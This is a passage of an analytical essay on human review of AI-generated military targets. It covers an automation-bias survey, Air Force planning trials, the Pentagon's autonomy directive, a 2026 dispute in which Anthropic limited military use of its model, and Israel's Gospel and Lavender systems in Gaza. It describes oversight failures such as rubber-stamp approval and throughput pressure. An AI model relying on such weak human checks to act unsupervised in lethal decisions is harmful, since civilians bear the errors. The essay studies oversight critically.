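Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more sceptical of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted errors once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to, so it is hard to attribute the gap to lessons about AI in particular.

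The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores should account for this, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the survey, and people who expect to command soldiers may take a military task more seriously. A stronger test would compare similar cadets with and without the training.

### Refusing advice and agreeing with it

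Kahn and colleagues conclude that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This follows if the table's figures for algorithm aversion are right, but the totals give reason to doubt the conclusion. If 702 people each do five easier rounds and receive AI advice in four-ninths of them, the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is 1,560, close to the reported total of 1,592. The reported total therefore appears to include every such round, whether or not the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

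About half of those rounds, or 796, would have had correct advice. For all 718 counted refusals to be real, the public's first answer would have had to be wrong in 90% of these 796 rounds, whereas guessing would make it wrong in only half. Many of the "refusals" were probably people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed with them. The cadets' figures have the same problem. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people who did not switch may just have been confident in their first answer, but that does not cover people who already agreed with the AI, and agreement isn't aversion.

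Algorithm aversion may still be a danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, where they say the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The official inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the computer's data was largely correct but did not identify the aircraft as civilian.

The same issue affects what the results imply for the correction assumption. Reviewers who make the same mistake as the machine have no correct answer to switch from, so the error goes through. The cadets would therefore catch fewer of a machine's errors than the almost 92% that their adjusted switching rate of 8.3% might suggest. As a rough estimate, if first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds and half the advice was wrong, cadets would have been right at first in about 199 of 258 rounds with wrong advice. Subtracting the 20 in which they switched leaves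 179, a catch rate of 69%. The same calculation gives 34% for the public. If a system made 50 wrong nominations, reviewers like the cadets would let about 15 through, and reviewers like the public about 33. These catch rates may be too high, because the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is reasonable to trust a tested system more in real life, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The cadets were relying on somebody else's assurance, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had, and that helps only if the assurance is accurate.

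### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software on work closer to that of a command post, in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first experiment's task as working out which actions against a target were possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force claimed that software made this seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

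In the DASH 2 experiment, teams had to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all of the AI plans were workable. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, and noticing them takes more expertise than noticing absurd ones.

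The official account was more positive, as TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Henley also reported that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

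In DASH 3, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up full courses of action, which set out how to carry out a mission and with what support. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software was right 97% of the time and that the tools were up to 90% faster.

That comparison is between the best of several tools and people as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them one hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations but also had to handle space, cyber and naval problems. People forgot parts of a roughly 20-page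 briefing, while the computer retained all of it. The company with the best tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand, so some of the tool's success came from human preparation. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force itself judged plans workable if they looked sound to the evaluators, without testing them against an enemy. The organisers also had to simulate weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 was therefore a limited test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described.

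Claude wanted people to go on checking the machine's plans for the foreseeable future, but the results leave it unclear how well they would do this. The participants in DASH 3 produced workable plans about half the time, and it isn't obvious that they could find the 3% of the best tool's plans that were bad. They might, since judging a plan is often easier than writing one, but none of the Air Force's accounts gives the share of bad machine plans that operators caught. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and used it as a starting point, as a reviewer should. She also said that the experience increased her trust, which is a benefit only if she still checks the remaining 20%.

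The amount of output is a problem for the capacity assumption. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. In practice, software would rank the solutions and people would look at the first few, so they would rely on the ranking as well as the plans. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the trials, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always be the final decision-maker, but that the number of available decisions was growing "faster and faster".

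In a May 2026 follow-up, one crew used the time it saved to complete more taskings, contrary to the time assumption, and the Air Force presented this as a success. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software, or about one every ten minutes (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The crew may still think as much about each tasking as before if the software took over only the searching and calculating, but nobody has reported measuring this. The operators also evaluated the software with its developers sitting directly behind them, which helps the developers improve it quickly but makes the evaluation less independent.

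### From a survey to a targeting cell

The aircraft survey differs most from a targeting cell in the order of events. Participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. With a decision-support system, the recommendation often comes first and may be the only reason anyone looks at a particular building or vehicle. Participants who had already answered "friendly" had a view of their own to defend, which an operator who starts from the machine's label may never form. Automation bias could therefore be considerably worse in targeting than the survey suggests.

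The advice in the survey was also wrong about half the time, and few armies would field a system that inaccurate. Better software can make people worse at reviewing its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

More accurate software is usually still worth having. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, the error rate was 5%, reviewers caught 80% of the errors, and ten wrong strikes went ahead. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, the number would reach ten again only if reviewers caught no errors at all. But if commanders respond to the better software by asking for more targets, the number of wrong strikes can rise. With 10,000 nominations, a 1% error rate and reviewers who catch only 40% of the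 errors, 60 wrong strikes go ahead.

Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission because participants never had a chance to act without a prompt. Cadets took the survey alone, in about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. Members of a real targeting cell work long shifts, answer messages and have superiors waiting for a decision. Cummings and colleagues report that chat messages can worsen performance in military control tasks, and that in one study a shared display also worsened it by adding to the workload. On the other hand, a real cell may have lawyers, several kinds of sensor and colleagues who can object, which the cadets lacked. The survey is a fair test of whether people give up a correct judgement when a machine contradicts them, but it cannot provide an error rate for a wartime targeting cell.

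The group with military training made fewer errors, which supports training as a remedy, although nobody knows which part of the training helped. General knowledge of AI looks like a less reliable remedy. RealKM (2025) describes two studies, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people used AI to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI tended to overestimate how well they had done. Solving logic problems is very different from targeting, but the result does not fit well with the idea that knowing more about AI makes people cautious.

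*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to ensure users understand a system's limits. It also finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as airline pilots, so a force would have to change its interfaces as well as set standards for its operators. One fairly simple change would be to have operators record their own identification before the software shows its answer, as the survey did. This would slow the chain down, and commanders who want speed would probably resist it.

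Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue for training soldiers' practical judgement, because people can notice morally important details that no designer listed in advance. In their example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human watching the video sees no weapon. They also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If that is right, even a well-trained reviewer can run out of it, so a commander who wants careful decisions has to limit how many each person makes in a shift.

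## The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

Since November 2012, the Pentagon has had a written policy on how much people must understand and control their weapons. The policy, Directive 3000.09, governs how the US armed forces develop, test and use weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version of the same title.

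The first version set conditions for fully autonomous lethal weapons and added a review by senior officials, but many people mistook it for a ban. Lawfare's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* recounts that Human Rights Watch called it the world's first moratorium on such weapons, and that some leaders inside the Pentagon treated the review process as a barrier to building them. The directive looked temporary only because every Pentagon directive needs renewal after ten years. It binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

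### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else by itself, including finding and identifying possible targets, choosing when to fire and homing in on the selected target.

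A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. If an operator picks out the earlier example's truck-mounted launcher on a screen and fires a homing missile at it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends a drone to search the farmland and destroy any launcher of that model, the weapon is autonomous, because the drone determines which vehicle fits the description.

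The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for missiles that search for their target only after launch, since the seeker may lock onto the wrong vehicle. The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly on tactics. A missile fired at a lone truck in a field easily fits the definition, but one fired at a truck on a crowded road might not.

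Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither explains what level is appropriate. The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both criticised the revision for leaving this unclear.

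The rest of the text does rule out the reading that a person must approve each shot. The requirement also applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition can fire without further approval. It mentions commanders as well as operators, and officials reviewing a design must consider how people will plan the weapon's use as well as how they will operate it. A commander can therefore exercise judgement hours before the weapon fires, by deciding where to send it, what it may attack and when it must stop. If the weapon cannot finish within the time and area its users intended, it must break off or request an operator's input.

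There is a good case for this flexibility. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a strike on a house, and a rule strict enough for the strike could delay the gun until a missile hits the ship. But a commander who exercises judgement in advance has to predict what will be in the area when the weapon attacks. Suppose a commander checks an area at noon, sees only military vehicles and releases a drone that attacks at 12.50. If a civilian lorry enters the area every ten minutes, about five have arrived since anyone looked. The directive gives no way to tell whether the commander exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

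Officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop when it uses autonomous capabilities. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive. The statement is true if it means that a person is involved somewhere, but not if it has the usual meaning, that a person must approve each engagement.

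### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

At the first review, officials mostly check designs and plans. For example, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the planned tests include an enemy's likely countermeasures. At the second, they must verify that tests have shown that the displays and training allow appropriate judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial later change to the algorithms, the targets or the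 surroundings requires a new review.

Several kinds of system don't need this review, as these hypothetical examples show.

| Example | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a launcher that an operator picked out | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any launcher of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous, for local defence | No |
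| A drone finds enemy radars by itself and jams them | Autonomous, but non-lethal and without physical force | No |
| A program ranks 1,000 buildings for staff to approve | Decision support | No |

The exemption for the ship's gun carries over existing practice from air defence. It covers systems in veto mode that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided that the systems select only equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot and Aegis had worked this way for decades. Because the exemption puts this practice in writing, it gives some support, at least for the United States, to Bode and Watts's claim that air defence set a standard for later policy.

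The exemption depends on how the forces intend to use a system. In 2003 Patriot's computer misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles, but a system meant to defend a base against missiles would qualify however often it made that error. Weapons with some of the best-documented failures of human supervision can therefore be exempt from the senior review. They still have to meet the directive's rules on testing, displays and training, which address many of the faults that investigators found after those losses. The exemption only removes the requirement for a senior official outside the normal procurement process to check that they do.

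The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

### What changed in 2023

In the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, one official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". This is fair for the definitions and the main requirement, but some of the smaller changes matter.

A few of the 2023 changes loosen the policy. In 2012 the exemption for supervised defences covered bases and vehicles with people in them, and a vehicle's defences had to be on board. It now also covers weapons that defend a base or ship from elsewhere over a network, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone could not be designed to start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 text omits this rule. A drone designed to choose targets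 in that situation would count as autonomous and need a senior review, so the omission may make little difference, but the old rule was a plain instruction to engineers. In 2012 nobody could waive the legal review. The revised waiver clause drops that restriction, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon the directive covers.

Other changes tighten the directive. Weapons must now stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, and those that use AI must meet the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Displays should clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, information that the officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to ready in 2003 needed.

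### Software that only nominates targets

The directive regulates a weapon's ability to select and engage targets, so software that proposes targets to a person mostly does not need the senior review. The 2023 text does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it would not cover a program that sorts intelligence and produces a list of targets. Even if the program were part of a weapon, the definition of "semi-autonomous" allows it to identify possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention, provided the operator selects which to engage.

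Under the directive, a drone that can destroy one launcher in an empty desert needs two rounds of senior approval, while a program that nominates 1,000 buildings in a city needs none. In the earlier example, a list of that length led to 30 wrong strikes when review was weak. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the usual target approvals still apply to each strike, but they don't measure how many of the program's mistakes the staff catch.

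A small change of wording might narrow the gap. The 2012 directive defined "target selection" as determining that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. The 2023 version defined it as "identification" of a target for engagement, which a program could be said to do. It would be hard to conclude much from this, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still allows software to identify possible targets.

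The directive therefore makes the correction and responsibility assumptions whenever an operator selects the target. An operator's power to choose is enough to keep a weapon out of the stricter category, however few of the machine's errors the operator rejects.

### Five seconds at Fiery Cross Reef

Some critics think the policy relies too heavily on people. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, argues that policymakers made wrong assumptions about how much time operators would have. Montgomery also thinks that when they insist on human judgement, they imply that it is better than a machine's, which may not be true.

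The paper opens with an imagined attack on an American destroyer, USS Nitze, as it sails close to Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. Because it is peacetime, the captain has set Aegis to fire only with an operator's permission. When the alarm sounds, missiles travelling at three times the speed of sound, about a kilometre a second, are less than five seconds away. An operator who took ten seconds to give permission would let them come ten kilometres closer. The ship's own missiles have only just left their launchers when it is hit.

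A swarm poses the same problem. If 60 drones arrive over two minutes, an operator who has to approve each shot has two seconds per drone. Montgomery argues that people in such situations are especially likely to misjudge who is a threat, and that machines could protect the ship better and do more to spare civilians. This would work only if crews had good reason to trust the machines, which requires that people can predict and trace what the machines do.

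The directive does not, however, require the approval mode that leads to the loss of the Nitze. It exempts supervised defence of a crewed ship from the senior review, and Montgomery notes that Aegis can operate autonomously. The captain uses approval mode because an accidental launch could look like an attack on China, which Montgomery treats as a serious danger. The scenario is therefore better evidence about when a captain should switch modes than about the directive, and a captain can decide that before any missile appears.

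The record on whether people or machines judge better is mixed, as the opposite errors of the Vincennes and Patriot crews show. Montgomery's argument is strongest for a fast object heading straight at a ship and much weaker for a strike on a building, which will still be there in an hour. If staff have only seconds to look at the building, it is usually because a commander wants a faster tempo.

### What an approval proves

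Other critics think a human decision satisfies the policy too easily. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing dealt with the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to its notice (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*).

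The experiments on automation bias support this criticism. In the aircraft survey, everyone gave a final answer in every round, but the cadets probably caught about twice the share of the machine's errors that the public did. A log of approvals would look the same for both groups, and it would look the same whether an officer had compared a building with fresh images for ten minutes or accepted it in five seconds.

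An armed force could measure the difference as the experimenters did, by putting, say, 20 targets it knows to be wrong into a training queue and counting how many the staff reject. If they reject 8, they are catching 40%. The directive requires something broadly similar for autonomous weapons that go through senior review, since tests must show that people can exercise judgement when using them. It has no such requirement for software that only makes recommendations.

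The Pentagon's answer to such concerns, as the official told NOTUS, is that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. That establishes who is to blame for a mistake, but not whether that person could have noticed it. A better defence of human approval is that even a weak check stops some wrong strikes, so the criticism is a reason to test and improve approval rather than drop it.

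### Faster adoption and an overdue update

In a January 2026 memorandum on speeding up the use of AI, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called for an "AI-first" fighting force in every part of the department. That spring he told senators that AI offered advantages in "targeting cycles", among other things, according to *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026).

The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a person initiates actions, and predicts a move from this approval mode to a veto mode, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious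 moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That response describes current systems, so it is compatible with what the doctrine says about possible future ones.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it annually after that. EPIC criticised the memorandum in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum still calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon in veto mode could meet that definition without anyone approving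 a shot.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. A new version might come with little notice. In Small Wars Journal (2026), the critic Tsotniashvili points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without congressional approval.

The number of weapons that need a review may soon grow. At the end of September Hegseth announced a planned command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He wants a path to it by October 2027, and the Army has ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports. The same few officials have to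 approve each new autonomous weapon twice, so they too could soon have more work than they can handle.

### Anthropic's limits

Early in 2026 the Pentagon also argued with Anthropic, the supplier of the AI model Claude, about who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic refused to give the armed forces unrestricted use of its tools because it was concerned about mass surveillance within the United States and fully automated attacks. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to eliminate human oversight of attacks but would not let a company impose conditions, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with a competitor, OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting,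 C4ISRNET reported.

Both sides said they wanted people to oversee attacks, so they disagreed mainly about who decides what that means and who can enforce it. A ban on fully automated attacks in a contract would have been stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after a review. The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to use lawful force, and that troops can't depend on a tool that a company might switch off. But a developer may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and a specific ban is easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" human judgement.

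Trump's June memorandum applies the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant limited exceptions.

### What Congress might put into law

With contractual limits largely ruled out and the directive open to revision, opponents of unsupervised weapons turned to Congress. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy letter, argues that federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. It asked the armed services committees to change this in the annual defence authorisation bill.

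The Senate's version of the bill for 2027 would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. The rule on planning attacks would cover software that nominates targets, which the directive leaves out, but it would also write an undefined phrase into law, as NOTUS notes. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and also ran the aircraft survey, supports a law that makes people central to decisions about force. The bill would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so its supporters evidently see no conflict between restricting military autonomy and developing it.

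A separate bipartisan bill from July is more specific. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Veto mode might meet this requirement, since the "or" means oversight alone is enough. Missile defence would be exempt, as in the directive. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI.

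This last provision comes closest to what the cases suggest is missing, because it would give the person who approves a strike some independent evidence. Its value would depend on the source, since a database that doesn't use AI can still be out of date. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. A useful version of the rule would also require that the second source be recent and that its conclusion not depend on the first.

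Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). This may help those who want firmer limits, though the July bill also had Republican support. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on AI could be outdated within six months. That is a good argument against writing technical definitions into law, but it applies much less to a duty to check a target against recent, independent evidence, since commanders could have followed the same duty on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

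## Target lists made by software in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used software to help produce lists of targets, which officers approved and aircraft bombed. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings, and Lavender marks people. Before reports of these systems emerged from Israel, much of the public warning about military AI had concerned weapons that fire by themselves, as Fortune (2024) noted. The US directive would class both systems as decision support and require no senior review of either.

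Two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call are the main public source on how officers used these systems. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) covers the Gospel and is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

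These sources are all anonymous, so outsiders can't judge their motives or what they were in a position to see. But they spoke from first-hand experience, and some defended the software. The number of sources behind each claim also varies. Four officers supported the figure of 37,000 people marked. Two described the limit on civilian deaths but gave different numbers. The well-known "20 seconds" of review seems to come from one officer describing his own routine.

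### People as the bottleneck

Two years before the war, the Israeli Brigadier General Y.S (2021) made the case for such software in *The Human-Machine Team*. He imagines a war in 2035 against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which by then has hidden more than 200,000 rockets in towns and villages. He wants 80,000 targets ready before the fighting starts and 1,500 new ones each day it continues. He argues that people could not keep up, because thousands of analysts would need years to compile the first list, and it would be going out of date within weeks or months.

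The Guardian later identified the writer as an officer named Sariel, according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024). Sariel already commanded Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, when the book was on sale, according to an article by the Haaretz journalist Amos Harel that Grunberg quotes in *Synergy*.

Y.S. sees a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. This goes against the time assumption, because it treats approval, like the search, as a delay to remove.

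He still wanted people involved in the process. In the passage, which is about rocket launchers, he hoped the software would show when the military could hit one without harming civilians. His model for the partnership is *havruta*, the Jewish tradition of studying in pairs. In a story he retells from the Talmud, Rabbi Yohanan loses a study partner who used to answer every idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. The replacement offers 24 reasons why each idea is right, and the rabbi despairs. A reviewer should do what the first partner did, but 1,500 new targets a day is one every 58 seconds around the clock, which leaves a single review team little time for objections.

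According to +972 Magazine, the book also contains a guide to building a "target machine" that scores people. A person's score might rise because they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant or change phones every few months. Harel writes that Y.S. credited a similar method with preventing dozens of attacks a month after a wave of stabbings in 2015. A false alarm in that work presumably led to a search or an arrest, after which investigators could clear the person, but clearing someone after bombing their house would be too late.

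### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses the Gospel. In November 2023 it said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" and improved the quality of intelligence. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military's target-producing machine generated 100 new targets a day once it was switched on in the 2021 fighting. In some earlier years, he said, staff had produced 50 in a whole year.

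Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. In earlier wars, the air force made 100 to 200 strikes a day and ran out of targets of military value within weeks. +972 Magazine suggests that the Gospel explains why it did not run out this time. That is plausible, but a target list also gets longer when commanders accept more kinds of building as targets. In the first five days, half of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and universities. Intelligence sources said the army bombed these mainly to put pressure on civilians. The military says it attacks only military targets.

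One member of the targeting unit said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt that the number of targets they produced mattered most. A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. A total of targets produced does not show how many were right, and the Air Force's truck count over Laos had the same weakness.

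### From a score to a strike

Israeli surveillance collects data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. A hypothetical civil defence worker could score 80 because his calls look like a militant's and his second-hand phone used to belong to one.

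People set the threshold that determines whether a score of 80 makes a man a target. B., a senior officer, said that commanders shouted at his team to bring them more targets, and that when there were too few, the team attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people, or 1.6% of Gaza's population. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, though the list also covered Islamic Jihad.

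About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or why the software had selected each person. For a junior target, an officer only had to confirm that the person was male, usually by listening to a voice. Software called "Where's Daddy?" then tracked the man and sent an alert when he entered his family's home. Officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a fixed limit. An aircraft then bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb because the army was saving its precision weapons. Sometimes the house was bombed when the man was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

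If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. But that rate was measured on one sample, and the threshold for listing someone kept changing. In an invented example, a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. Lowering it adds 10,000 people who resemble militants less closely, 30% of them wrongly. The list now contains 5,000 mistakes among 30,000 people, or about 17%, but officers still believe the error rate is 10%.

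The staff who checked the sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on data about employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified.

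### What twenty seconds could establish

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In that time he could hear whether a voice was a man's. The army reasoned that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Listening for a man's voice would catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would miss a phone passed to a son or brother, which B. called a common error, or a man with the same name as a militant.

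The share of errors that review catches, d in the formula for wrong approvals, could therefore be no higher than the share of wrongly marked people who were women. For men, d was practically zero. To recognise the civil defence worker, B. would have needed to know where the man worked, how he got the phone and which features had raised his score.

This differs from what the experiments on automation bias measured. The West Point cadets were trying to spot wrong advice and sometimes failed. On the officers' account, the army knew its check would miss most errors and accepted them in advance. One source said the protocol was to go ahead even when unsure about a particular person, because the results were fine statistically. The correction assumption failed mainly because of an order, and better training for reviewers would not have helped unless the army had also let them look at the evidence.

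One source defended the practice by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes almost 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete in eight days. At a full working day each, perhaps closer to the old procedure for senior commanders, the same analysts would need a year. The source is therefore right that the old procedure was out of reach, but there was time for checks much longer than 20 seconds. The Gospel's targeting unit alone had hundreds of staff. Although they had other work and the list kept changing, the 20-second check seems to reflect the army's priorities more than necessity.

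B. had a better argument. He said that he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Grief and anger could well impair human reviewers' judgement, and nobody has published an error rate for the old manual process. But angry or frightened people still chose the system's threshold, its definition of a militant and the size of the bomb.

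By these accounts, the time assumption also failed. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Another said that if a strike fell through, staff moved on because another 36,000 targets were waiting.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. The IDF describes its information systems as tools for analysts, who it says must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own, stricter directives.

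In its reply, the military also says that commanders must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm separately for each target. They must judge this on the information available beforehand, so a bad result doesn't prove that they broke the law. Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and the military says that its legal policy on this did not change during the war. It says that Hamas places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools and uses civilians as shields. It also says that it chooses munitions to suit each target and its surroundings, that most are precision-guided, that aircraft can drop unguided bombs accurately, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response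 to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) begins by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact".

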